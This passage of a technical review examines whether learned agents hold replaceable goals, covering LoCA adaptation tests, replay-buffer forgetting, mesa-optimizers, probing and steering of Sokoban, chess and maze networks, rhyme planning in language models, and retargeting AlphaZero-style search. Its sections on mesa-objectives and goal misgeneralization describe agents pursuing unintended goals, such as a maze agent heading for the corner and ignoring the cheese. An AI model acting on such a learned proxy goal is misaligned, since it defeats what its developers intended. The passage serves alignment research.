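In cell 3, the planner looks one step ahead, finds that cell 2 is now worth little, and moves right. In cell 4, it uses the outdated value of 3.60 for cell 3 and moves left. An agent that starts anywhere outside the boundary ends up moving between cells 3 and 4 until the episode ends. Its world model is correct, including the new payoff, but its decisions depend on amortized values that its planning never updates. Updating randomly chosen cells fixes this, because the new payoff eventually affects every value.

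The planner with the two-step model fails even though it updates states everywhere. Its model predicts where the agent will be two steps after an action, but the second step depends on what the agent normally does next, so the predictions reflect the old goal. In Phase 1, an agent in cell 5 that stepped right would then follow its policy and step left, back to cell 5. The model therefore records that stepping right from cell 5 leads to cell 5. It does not record that two steps right would reach the second exit, because the agent rarely took that route.

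Van Seijen and colleagues measured the effect of looking further ahead in this way. All the planners in this comparison updated only their current state.

| Steps predicted by the model | Regret when learning the new task from scratch | Regret after Phases 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42,980 | 1,680 |
| 2 | 40,250 | 24,870 |
| 5 | 34,510 | 34,770 |

Predicting five steps at once made learning a single task faster, but it removed all the benefit of earlier training. A developer who judged these agents by how quickly they learned one task would choose the design that was hardest to retarget. The two-step and five-step models are deliberately crude, but any system whose predictions summarize the consequences of its own habits could have the same problem.

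### MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2

Van Seijen and colleagues tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The first exit was at the top of the hill, and the second required the car to be almost stationary at the bottom. MuZero's regret was 2,240 in its best setting, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa. MuZero was slightly slower than Sarsa when both learned the new task from scratch, so its lower regret shows that it had learned something reusable. But an ideal planner would have had a regret of 0 on a task this simple. MuZero's regret in other settings ranged from 2,460 to 6,120, and doubling the number of simulations in its search made little difference.

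Wan and colleagues trace part of the problem to how MuZero trains its value function. MuZero stores the state values it estimates during search and later uses them as training targets. In Phase 2, the targets for states outside the boundary date from Phase 1, so further training on them teaches the network the old values again. In this respect, MuZero resembles the planner that updates only its current state. Wan and colleagues based this explanation on MuZero's design and did not test it by changing MuZero.

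PlaNet and DreamerV2 are agents that learn a world model from images. PlaNet plans at decision time, while DreamerV2 uses its model only to train a policy. PlaNet couldn't solve Mountain Car, probably because an exit is 80 to 120 steps away. Van Seijen and colleagues therefore couldn't draw any conclusion about how it adapts. Wan and colleagues instead tested both agents on Reacher, the simulated two-jointed arm, with two targets and the one-way boundary around one of them. Both agents learned Phase 1 well but didn't adapt in Phase 2.

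Both agents learn the reward function too, as part of the same network-based model. They train it on a replay buffer, a large store of past experience from which they draw random samples. In Phase 2 the buffer still contains many records of the first target paying 4. Suppose a network minimizes its squared error on a buffer in which a fraction $q$ of the records for this target are old. Its best prediction is

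$$4q+1(1-q)=1+3q.$$

With equal numbers of old and new records, it predicts 2.5. The prediction falls below the second target's reward of 2 only when more than two thirds of the records are new. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) found that DreamerV2 with a large buffer estimated the first target's reward at about 2.5 at the end of Phase 2. An agent with that estimate has good reason to keep going to the first target, even if it plans well.

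Wan and colleagues also tried clearing the buffer at the start of Phase 2, which gave the agents a hint they wouldn't normally have. This caused a different problem. DreamerV2 learned the first target's new reward correctly, but its reward predictions everywhere else became completely wrong. Neural networks often lose old knowledge when they train only on new data, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The reward model used the same weights for both targets, so without examples from outside the boundary, learning the new reward also changed its other predictions.

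The two agents with outdated buffers also performed poorly in Phase 3, when they could see the whole environment again. Even with much longer training, DreamerV2 kept going to the target that had become worse. When an agent's old habits determine what new data it collects, retargeting it can therefore take more training than starting with a new agent, as the corridor case suggested.

### Removing the outdated data

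Wan and colleagues got one method to adapt in an environment with too many states for a table. It was a version of Dyna, an older algorithm that learns a world model and uses imagined steps to update its values. They used a linear model with fixed, sparse features, so each new observation affected predictions for only a few similar states. They also made it plan from states the agent had visited. This version adapted almost perfectly in Mountain Car, even when many of the car's moves were random. When they replaced the linear parts with neural networks, it again struggled to adapt, and with enough further training the model forgot the second exit's reward completely.

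Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues kept the neural networks and changed the buffer. When a normal buffer fills up, it discards its oldest records, regardless of where in the environment they come from. When theirs holds too many records from near the agent's latest observation, it discards the oldest of those. In Phase 2, this removes records of the first exit giving a reward of 4 and keeps records from the rest of the environment. The agent judges which states are near each other using a separate network, trained early on to place two states close together if a single action leads from one to the other.

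With this buffer, a neural-network version of Dyna adapted in Mountain Car and a small grid world, and PlaNet and DreamerV2 both adapted in Reacher. The Mountain Car agent kept about 30,000 records, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer. In the grid world, two large ordinary buffers also led to nearly optimal behaviour for a while, because they held enough new records to correct the first exit's reward and enough old ones to preserve everything else. Performance fell as the useful old records dropped out.

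PlaNet and DreamerV2 could pursue the new goal once their reward models were accurate, which is good evidence that they had not failed earlier because their goals could not be separated from their competence. But the tasks were easy. A target in Reacher is about 25 actions away on average, exploration was simple, and only the rewards changed. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues say that harder tasks may also require changes to how DreamerV2 plans.

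Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, came closer to building an agent with a goal slot. In the more efficient of their two designs, the world model has one shared body and several small output modules, each predicting rewards for one region of the environment. When a reward looks wrong, the agent identifies the region it came from and discards the old records for that region. It then retrains that region's reward module, keeping the rest of the world model frozen, and uses the corrected model to update its value estimates for the whole environment.

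These agents adapted much faster than agents with the selective buffer on the same kinds of task. They also adapted when Alver and colleagues added noise to the rewards and made the area around the first exit slippery. In this design, a developer can identify which part of the world model holds each reward. The competence that doesn't depend on the reward stays frozen, although the value function still has to change.

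The agent's design also suits the test unusually well. The agent groups states with similar rewards into regions, and in every run it found three: the first exit, the second exit and everywhere else. LoCA then changes the reward in only one of them. Alver and colleagues didn't test a new goal that cut across these regions, such as rewarding the left half of the environment, which would probably require changing several modules at once.

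### Newer world models

PlaNet and DreamerV2 are old for this field. Dreamer has since had two major successors, and DreamerV3 has learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings, though with a separate training run for each. It is uncertain whether these newer models would pass LoCA without special treatment. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, published in October 2026, still relies on the results from Wan and colleagues in discussing the test. It also describes an experiment in which DreamerV3 substantially forgot earlier Atari games while learning new ones. Because DreamerV3 also learns from a replay buffer, this result suggests that forgetting has remained a problem for at least one more generation of models.

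Some recent experiments change something other than the reward. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) reports that a scale-model car needed about 40,000 steps to adapt from simulation to the real world, and about 10,000 to adapt to a single change in how the real car behaved. The paper leaves reward changes for future work and suggests that they could teach the car to drift on purpose.

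*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) tested planning on unfamiliar tasks. The researchers started with a world model of 350 million parameters, built like Dreamer 4 and trained on 200 tasks. They gave it a text description of each new task but no further training. They scaled the scores so that random actions get 0 and an expert gets 1. On six variants of familiar tasks, with a different background, object or maze layout, the original model scored 0.246 and their improved version scored 0.307. In four new environments, neither did meaningfully better than random.

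This test is much harder than LoCA because the new environments had both new rewards and new dynamics. We therefore can't tell whether the model failed because it represented the goal incorrectly or because it predicted the environment incorrectly. The model also planned poorly on its training tasks, where the two versions scored 0.175 and 0.199. For these systems, competence may be a more pressing problem than retargeting.

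### If the objective arrives ready-made

Passing LoCA requires more than a separable objective. The agent must also notice that a reward has changed, learn the new one from a small part of the environment and keep everything else it knew. Bostrom's and Armstrong's thought experiments don't involve these abilities, because a designer installs the goal and the agent doesn't have to discover it. An agent can therefore fail LoCA and still have an objective that an engineer could replace.

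Much of the difficulty can come from missing information, as an experiment on changed transitions illustrates. *Physical Experience Builds Continual Spatial World Models* (2026) closes a gate on an agent's usual route through a maze. An agent that was told directly about the closure abandoned the route almost immediately. An agent that had to see the closed gate took longer the further away it started, and an agent that couldn't update kept heading for the gate and failed.

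If an engineer replaced each LoCA agent's learned reward function with the correct new one, old reward records in the buffer would no longer matter, because the agent wouldn't use them to learn the reward. The forgetting in Phase 2 would also disappear, since no narrow training would take place. PlaNet might then pass, because it has no policy network or value function to preserve the old goal and would score its next plans with the new rewards. Its model would still have to represent whatever the new rewards depend on.

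Outdated values would remain a problem. In the seven-cell corridor, the planner that updates only its current state already had the correct payoffs in its world model, so installing them again would change nothing. With its values frozen, it would still move between cells 3 and 4. DreamerV2 would also fail while frozen, because its policy chooses actions without using the reward function. Both agents could correct this without gathering new experience, by using their world models to recalculate values or retrain the policy. They therefore fail the separability test but could still be easy to retarget.

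The model tied to the old policy is harder to repair. Even if the two-step planner gets the correct payoffs, including in its stored reward predictions, and recalculates every value, its model still predicts that the agent will turn back after stepping right from cell 3, 4 or 5. It therefore goes left from cell 4 and earns a discounted 0.81, although going right would earn 1.62. More planning with the same model gives the same answer. The agent would have to learn a new model, or its designers would have to give it one that predicts a single step. The successor representation has a related weakness, because its stored visits also assume the old policy.

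LoCA is also easier than the general case because both exits gave some reward during Phase 1, so the agent had reason to learn about each, and because its training episodes started everywhere. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues point out that an agent normally collects most of its later data along the route it already prefers, and its predictions elsewhere get worse. A truly new goal might involve a place the agent had stopped visiting, and the agent could then fail because it knew too little about that place, like the planner whose model merged the red and blue rooms. This is one reason researchers have begun to train world models without any reward.

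## Looking inside trained networks for a goal and a search

The experiments so far changed an agent's reward or removed its search, then measured its behaviour. But an agent without an external search may still search internally, and researchers can look inside its network for that search and its goal.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term mesa-optimizer for a trained network that searches over options using an objective it represents explicitly. Whether a system does this depends on its internal structure, and behaviour alone doesn't establish it. For example, a bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but its designer, not the cap, searched for a way to do that.

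The base objective is the criterion that training uses to select a network, and the mesa-objective is the criterion that the network uses to select its outputs. The two can differ. Suppose an agent gets a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour either. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that had learned "reach something red" would navigate skilfully to the furniture.

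John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a remedy in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Someone with very good tools for reading networks would find the network's search process and its internal representation of the goal people want, then point the search at that goal. In the maze, this would mean replacing "something red" with "a door" and leaving the route-finding unchanged. Wentworth argues that this would eliminate the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective, although people would still have to choose the right goal. He doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

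The proposal requires more than a mesa-optimizer, because a network could represent its objective explicitly and still search with shortcuts that work only for that objective. If someone then replaced the objective, the agent would pursue the new one with shortcuts suited only to the old one.

### Reading and editing activations

As a network processes an input, it computes intermediate numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from these numbers, such as which way an agent will push a box ten moves from now. If the probe succeeds, the activations may contain that information. But the probe might have computed the answer itself, so researchers train a second probe on the raw input and compare the two.

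Even a good probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects. To test this, researchers change the activations to represent something else and see whether the network's behaviour changes to match. They can compare the result with the effect of random changes of the same size, since those would also disturb the network.

In a box-pushing puzzle, a successful edit might change the agent's current plan, so that a box goes round the other side of a wall to the same target. It might change the network's record of where the target is, so that the box goes to another square. Or it might change the criterion by which the agent judges outcomes, so that it tries to keep boxes off the targets. Only a change of criterion, followed by competent behaviour, would show that the agent has a separable objective. An agent that goes to whatever location someone writes into its activations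 has a goal that can be replaced within a limited family of goals, like the goal-conditioned policies described earlier.

### Plans in a Sokoban network

Researchers have studied internal planning most thoroughly in networks that play Sokoban. In each level, the player must push four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the level impossible to solve.

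Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) on this game. The network keeps a memory laid out as a grid that matches the board, and passes it through three layers three times before each move. It has no separate world model or programmed search. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels, while three networks with a built-in planning structure solved 84%, 57% and 56%.

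Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects. They expected a planner to generalize to new situations, to learn from relatively little data, and to do better with more time. When they forced the trained DRC to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level, it solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels. A simpler recurrent network, without the grid-shaped memory, didn't improve with the wait. When DRC was trained on four boxes and tested on seven, its success rate fell by only 3.5%. These results suggest the network computes something step by step, but they don't show what it computes.

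In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues trained probes on the activations of a DRC network. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe could also predict "never". The probes used only the activations for that square, yet they did far better than probes given the board itself.

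Together, the predictions for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Sometimes a route ran into an obstacle and the network replaced it with a longer one. When the agent had to wait for five steps, the predictions became more accurate during the wait.

To test whether these routes controlled the agent, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. They added the probe's "never" pattern to the squares on the short route and, at the start of the long route, added the pattern for the appropriate direction. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table shows the success rates over 200 levels of each type, both for these edits and for edits of similar size that used random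 probes.

| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Random edits | Agent pushes a box the long way | Random edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between random probes. The comparison is still clear in the third layer, especially for boxes. But the edits changed only the agent's plan. It still put every box on a target, so the experiment leaves open whether its goal could be changed.

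Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tried similar edits on difficult levels from the standard collection, using a method that set the probe's output more precisely. They also tested probes for the next box the agent would move and the next target it would fill. F1 in the table measures accuracy, penalizing both false alarms and misses. In the last column, an edit counts as successful if any of the alternatives worked, excluding moves that would obviously get a box stuck.

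| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that changed the action as intended | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the agent's direction predicts well but gives little control over the agent, so researchers need to test both prediction and control. The next-target probe comes closest here to showing where the agent is heading, but editing the information it reads had almost no effect. That information may be a by-product of the plan for the boxes.

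When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the agent to follow a poor plan and then stopped, the network usually formed a better plan and followed that. The edits therefore hadn't removed whatever makes it favour good solutions. The researchers looked for a number representing each plan's value, couldn't find one, and concluded with low confidence that the network doesn't generate several plans and pick the one with the highest predicted value.

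### How the network builds a plan

A year later, a partly overlapping team, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), traced the plans back to the weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They examined all 96 channels of the network's memory, each of which holds one number for each square of the board. They found 59 "path channels" that store planned movements. For example, a high number in a "push right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Erasing what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased random sets of 37 path channels, which cut the share by 41.3%.

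The network builds a plan in stages. Filters that detect boxes, targets and the agent start short pieces of path next to them. Other weights, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, lengthen each piece by a square or so at a time. These weights encode where a push in a given direction takes a box, so they act partly as a world model. When a path reaches a wall, negative numbers produced by the wall spread back along the path and erase it, which lets another path grow. If two directions compete on the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

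Edits to these parts had the expected effects. When the researchers made the numbers at certain wall squares positive, the network planned a path straight through the wall. When they cut the connections through which competing directions suppress each other, both paths remained active. Strengthening the extension kernels by a factor of 1.4 let the network solve a level on a 40×40 board, although it had trained only on 10×10 boards. The researchers found the same main components in four other, separately trained networks.

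Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer and shows that such agents exist. The 2024 study had looked for a value attached to each plan. The 2025 study found something like a value in the activations that store the plan: paths that connect to targets become stronger, paths that hit obstacles become weaker, and the network selects the strongest path.

This learned value leaves out part of the training reward. The agent received 10 for finishing a level, 1 for each box placed on a target, and −0.1 for every step, but the path channels contain no penalty for length. The network still usually picks the shorter of two paths, because paths grow at a limited speed and the two ends of a short path meet sooner. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

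Suppose a level has one solution of 30 steps and another of 40. Ignoring discounting, and assuming that no box leaves a target, the first earns $10+4-3=11$ and the second earns $10+4-4=10$. Changing the reward for each step from −0.1 to 0.1 makes the totals 17 and 18. A planner with a written reward function would compare the new totals and switch to the longer solution. DRC has no step cost to edit, so an engineer would have to change how paths grow to favour long paths on every board while still producing paths that work.

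Whether DRC counts as a mesa-optimizer under the definition from Hubinger and colleagues depends on what it means to represent an objective explicitly. Its search is well documented, but its objective is spread across the filters that start paths at targets, the strengths of the paths and the speed at which they grow. Only some of these parts look replaceable. The extension kernels describe the effects of pushes, which would be the same for any goal, but none of the edits made the agent aim for a different result, such as keeping boxes off the targets.

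### Look-ahead in a chess network

Sokoban networks are small, and researchers chose DRC because it already behaved like a planner. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela's network without its tree search, as in the playing-strength tests described earlier. The network processes each square much as a language model processes a word, so researchers can examine what information it keeps at each square.

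The researchers chose tactical puzzles that the network solved, that have a single best line of play, and that are hard to solve without considering future moves. They then disturbed the activations at individual squares and measured how much the odds of the correct move fell. Disturbing the squares to which pieces would move later in the best line had unusually large effects. They also found that some attention heads, which carry information between squares, link the destinations of the first and third moves. Information about the third move, which is the player's next move after the opponent's reply, therefore influences the choice of the first.

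Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended this work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. It also appears to follow more than one line of play. But the look-ahead varied greatly with the position, so the network doesn't run the same search on every board.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) used the same selection to obtain 23,601 solved positions and repeated the tests on a separate set of "forgotten" puzzles, for which the network loses the right answer. The tests on forgotten puzzles were meant to show whether look-ahead had failed or something else had overruled it. The paper concludes that learned priors, the network's general tendencies to favour certain moves, can override its look-ahead.

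The edits by Jenner and colleagues disrupted the network's current plan by damaging its information about a later move. They didn't give the network a new goal, such as losing on purpose or protecting its pawns at all costs. Even if someone redirected the look-ahead toward such a goal, the priors would still favour moves that are good for winning, and in some positions they would determine the network's move.

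### A maze agent with two attractions

Researchers could study goals more directly in an agent that had learned the wrong one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese to random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. It could still find its way through unfamiliar mazes, so its competence had carried over but the intended goal had not.

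In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) steered a maze agent from this line of work by editing a few of its activations. In one method, they recorded the activations with and without cheese in the maze and took the difference. When they subtracted this "cheese vector" as the agent moved, the agent behaved as though the cheese were absent. The vector also worked in another maze, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The vector therefore seems to encode where the cheese is. Subtracting it changes the agent's record of its target, but doesn't show how the agent would evaluate cheese somewhere else.

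A second vector came closer to changing the criterion. Mini and colleagues altered a maze so that the agent could reach the extreme top right, and recorded how the activations changed. Adding that change to the activations in the original maze drew the agent more strongly towards the corner, and vectors from one maze often worked in others. They suggest that the network tracks a priority for going to the top right, and that the vector raises it.

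If this is right, part of the agent's criterion is adjustable after training, because an engineer could change how much the corner matters compared with the cheese. But the agent acquired both attractions in training, so strengthening one doesn't show that it could competently pursue a third goal, such as visiting every dead end. The evidence for transfer is also mostly qualitative and comes from particular mazes.

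### Rhymes chosen in advance

A language model writes one word at a time, so it can write a better rhyming couplet if it chooses the last word before starting the second line. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They traced how the model's features (patterns of activation with a recognizable meaning) affect one another and the output.

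TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries* describes an experiment on a couplet whose second line the model had ended with "rabbit". A feature for words that rhyme with "it" was already active at the start of that line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" but left the rhyme feature alone, the model ended the line with "habit". When they suppressed the rhyme feature, it ended the line with "jaguar".

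Suppressing "rabbit" removed the current plan, and the model found another word that met the same requirement. Suppressing the rhyme feature removed the requirement itself, and the model completed the line without it. The second edit is the clearest case in these studies of changing something like a criterion, but the criterion is very limited. Rhymes differ from poem to poem, so the model must have learned to accept a different one each time, and the rhyme sound acts more like an input than a final goal.

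Later work on downloadable models found that the mechanism varies. *What's the plan?* (2026) identified a feature for words that rhyme with "night" in Google's Gemma 2 9B. The feature tends to be active on the last word of a couplet's first line and on the line break that follows, and the researchers could steer the coming rhyme at both places. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has a similar feature for the same words, but it isn't especially active at the line break, and steering there doesn't work. Llama might choose its rhyme later, by retrieving information from the first line. Findings about planning in one language model therefore may not hold for another of similar size.

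*Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses two definitions to distinguish reading from steering. A place in the network has a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can predict the coming rhyme much better from there than from elsewhere. It is a "causally active planning site" only if replacing its activations with those from a poem with a different rhyme substantially redirects the output to that rhyme. Even passing the stricter test shows only that the rhyme can be replaced, while the goal of writing a couplet would stay the same.

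### Whether anyone could redirect these searches

Readers of Wentworth's proposal argued about whether trained networks would contain a search that could serve a new goal. One critic pointed out that a network limited to $10^{15}$ operations can't consider $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, and most of its skill would then be in generating them. If the criterion for the final choice were replaced, the agent would pick the plan that best met the new criterion, but only from plans generated for the old goal. The hospital planner described earlier has the same weakness, because a language model supplied its candidate plans.

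Wentworth replied that good shortcuts often depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, one can estimate the distance to any square by ignoring the walls and measuring in a straight line. The same method helps in searching for the cheese or the exit. He expects capable networks to learn general methods for producing such shortcuts, because they have to solve many kinds of subproblem. Only the outermost search would need a new target, and it could keep setting subproblems as before.

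The Sokoban findings partly support each side. The extension kernels are the sort of shortcut Wentworth has in mind, since knowing where a push takes a box is useful for any arrangement of targets, and they still worked on much larger boards. But the network's way of favouring short solutions is specific to its training reward and is part of the same growth process that builds the paths.

Another reader used Stockfish to argue that specialized shortcuts usually prevail. Stockfish's search could serve many goals, but the judgements that speed it up estimate who is likely to win. Making it keep as many pawns as possible instead would mean replacing those judgements and its tables of solved endgames. The result on forgotten puzzles suggests that a learned chess network could be even harder to redirect, since its look-ahead and its priors are in the same weights and the priors sometimes override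 the look-ahead.

A third reader expected, as Carlsmith does, that a network able to handle many unfamiliar tasks would have methods that serve more than one goal. A redirected system might then be useful even if less efficient than one trained for the new goal. Wentworth thought that even a human's search could be redirected. His critic doubted that anyone could redirect an adult human's search as a whole, even with full access to the brain. The critic also expected AI systems to be more closely tuned to their training than Wentworth expected them to be.

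This disagreement fits fairly well with how each network was trained. DRC and Leela were each trained for one goal, so nothing in training favored keeping that goal replaceable, and the published edits changed their plans. The language models had to use a different rhyme in every poem, and researchers could replace the rhyme. With so few networks, the pattern is only suggestive. Running the separability test on a Sokoban network, with an edit that gave it a new goal, would provide stronger evidence.

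## Game engines that combine search with trained networks

The search in an AlphaZero-type engine is ordinary code that calls a trained network, so nobody has to look for it in the weights. A programmer who wants the engine to pursue a different goal can change how the code scores a finished game. But the original goal also shaped the network, and the search uses the network's outputs at every step.

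### Where the objective enters the search

AlphaZero's search has access to the rules of the game. When a simulated line of play reaches the end, the search uses the rules to score it as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. These scores are the written objective, and replacing them would take a few lines of code.

Most simulations stop long before the end of the game, and the network's value output then estimates the result. AlphaZero's training fitted this output to the results of earlier games, so it estimates the old payoffs for games in which both players are trying to earn them.

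The policy prior also reflects the old objective, because the network learned it by imitating searches that used the old payoffs and values. It contains no payoffs that a programmer could edit. It affects play by influencing which moves the search tries. At each position $s$ in the tree, a simulation follows the move

$$a^\star=\arg\max_a\left[Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}\right].$$

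$Q$ is the move's average evaluation, $P$ its prior and $N$ its visit count. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the bonus. New payoffs can enter the formula only through $Q$, where the search averages them with the network's old value estimates.

### A good move with a low prior

Suppose we change the payoffs, and a different move becomes best. The network gives this move a prior of 0.01 and the old favourite a prior of 0.99. Suppose also that their value estimates are equal. The $Q$ terms then cancel, and so do $c$ and the square root, which are the same for both moves. The search simply picks the larger of

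$$\frac{0.99}{1+N_{\text{old}}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.01}{1+N_{\text{new}}}.$$

The new move's term is 0.01 until its first visit. The old move's term falls to 0.01 at 98 visits, so if ties go to the old move, the new move gets its first simulation only after the old one has 99 visits. From then on, the new move gets about one simulation in every hundred.

Now suppose the new goal requires a second move that also has a prior of 0.01, and the opponent has only one possible reply in between. About 1% of simulations reach the position where this second move is available, and the search needs about 100 visits there before it tries the move. Trying the whole line once therefore takes about 10,000 simulations. A line with three such moves would take about a million. AlphaZero and MuZero used 800 simulations per move in board games, so they would try the first new move about eight times without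 trying the second.

Some engines delay trying new moves even longer. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) introduced KataGo, an open-source Go program that follows AlphaZero's method. KataGo initially scores an untried move below the average for the position. In our example the reduction is about 0.2, on a scale where a win is 1 and a loss is −1. With Wu's published constants, KataGo would first simulate the new move after about 500 visits to the old one.

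Once the search has tried the new move, any advantage that appears in $Q$ will attract more simulations. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020) worked out how this competes with the prior in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*. They showed that after $N$ simulations, each move's share of the visits, $y(a)$, approximately solves

$$\max_y\left[\sum_a y(a)\,Q(s,a)-\lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(P,y)\right],\qquad \lambda_N\approx\frac{c}{\sqrt N}.$$

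The first term is the average value of the moves. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the visits match the prior and grows as they depart from it. The search therefore behaves as though it had two objectives, high value and closeness to the network's trained prior. The second matters less as the number of simulations increases.

We can use this result to estimate how much search a new goal needs. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) points out that the solution makes value plus bonus equal for every move. If the new move is better by $\Delta$, it gets half of the visits when

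$$\frac{0.99\,\lambda_N}{0.5}=\Delta+\frac{0.01\,\lambda_N}{0.5},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \sqrt N\approx\frac{1.96\,c}{\Delta}.$$

With $c=1.25$, an advantage of 0.1 takes about 600 simulations to overcome the prior, and an advantage of 0.01 takes about 60,000. The search can therefore pick a move that is much better under the new objective but may miss one that is only slightly better.

A programmer could weaken the prior by lowering $c$. According to *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021), a very large $c$ makes the search reproduce the prior, and a $c$ near zero makes it choose the move with the highest estimated value. But lowering $c$ does not help the new move in our first calculation, because $c$ cancels when the values are equal. According to the same paper, staying close to a prior learned from human games makes the engine play more like a person.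 In that case, the prior is part of what the designers want.

### Old values at the edge of the search

More simulations help only if they return values for the new objective. Suppose a programmer reverses the payoffs so that the engine should try to lose, and leaves the network alone. One move leads to positions that the network values at 0.8, and another leads to positions that it values at −0.8. A fraction $f$ of the simulations through each move reach the end of the game, where the first move always wins and the second always loses. The average evaluations are

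$$Q_1=0.8(1-f)-f,\qquad Q_2=-0.8(1-f)+f.$$

If a tenth of the simulations reach the end of the game, the winning move averages 0.62 and the losing move −0.62, so the engine still plays the winning move. It switches to the losing move only when more than 44% of the simulations reach the end. Almost none do in the opening, so the engine would play to win for most of the game and start playing to lose when checkmate was close.

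The programmer could also reverse the sign of the network's value estimates. This would help, but the estimates would still be for a game in which both players keep trying to win. A player who wants to lose to an ordinary opponent can give away an extra queen, but the reversed estimates would count that queen as a serious obstacle.

### MuZero's learned payoffs

AlphaZero's payoffs for winning, drawing and losing are defined outside its network. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go without being given the rules, and its search uses learned predictions even for the result of a finished game.

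Schrittwieser and colleagues built MuZero from three functions. A representation function converts the board or screen into a hidden state, an array of numbers. A dynamics function takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the reward and the next hidden state. A prediction function takes a hidden state and outputs a policy prior and a value. The search looks ahead by applying the dynamics function repeatedly.

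| What the search needs | AlphaZero's source | MuZero's source |
|---|---|---|
| Where a move leads | Rules | Network |
| Which moves are legal | Rules | Rules for the current position, network for later ones |
| Result of a finished game | Rules | Network |
| Value of an unfinished game | Network | Network |
| Which moves to try first | Network | Network |

In training, MuZero starts from a recorded position and predicts five steps ahead along the actions it actually took. At each step $k$, it compares its predicted reward $r^k$, value $v^k$ and policy $\mathbf p^k$ with the reward it received, $u$, a better estimate of the return, $z$, and the move probabilities from its search, $\boldsymbol\pi$. Apart from a penalty on large weights, the loss is

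$$l_t=\sum_{k=0}^{5}\left[l^r(u_{t+k},r^k)+l^v(z_{t+k},v^k)+l^p(\boldsymbol\pi_{t+k},\mathbf p^k)\right].$$

Training uses this sum to adjust the weights of all three functions together, so the dynamics function learns to produce hidden states that are useful for predicting the old rewards, values and policies.

A programmer can't retarget MuZero by changing the payoff for a finished game, because its search has no rule for recognizing when a game has ended. A simulation can continue past checkmate, and the network has learned to keep predicting the same result. The programmer could try to replace the predicted reward with a written formula, but the formula would have to work on hidden states. MuZero's training doesn't require a hidden state to resemble the real board or to contain enough information to reconstruct it. As with the value-equivalent model that merged the red and blue rooms,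 the hidden state may lack information the new reward depends on, such as how many pawns a player still has.

Removing the prior's influence by giving every move the same prior would also make MuZero's search spend simulations on illegal moves. MuZero checks whether moves are legal only in the current position. Deeper in the search, it relies on its network to give illegal moves very little probability.

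### How far MuZero's model can be trusted

He and colleagues tested how well MuZero's model predicts the results of behaviour that differs from MuZero's own. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a simulated spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then compared each model's predicted rewards with those from the real environment.

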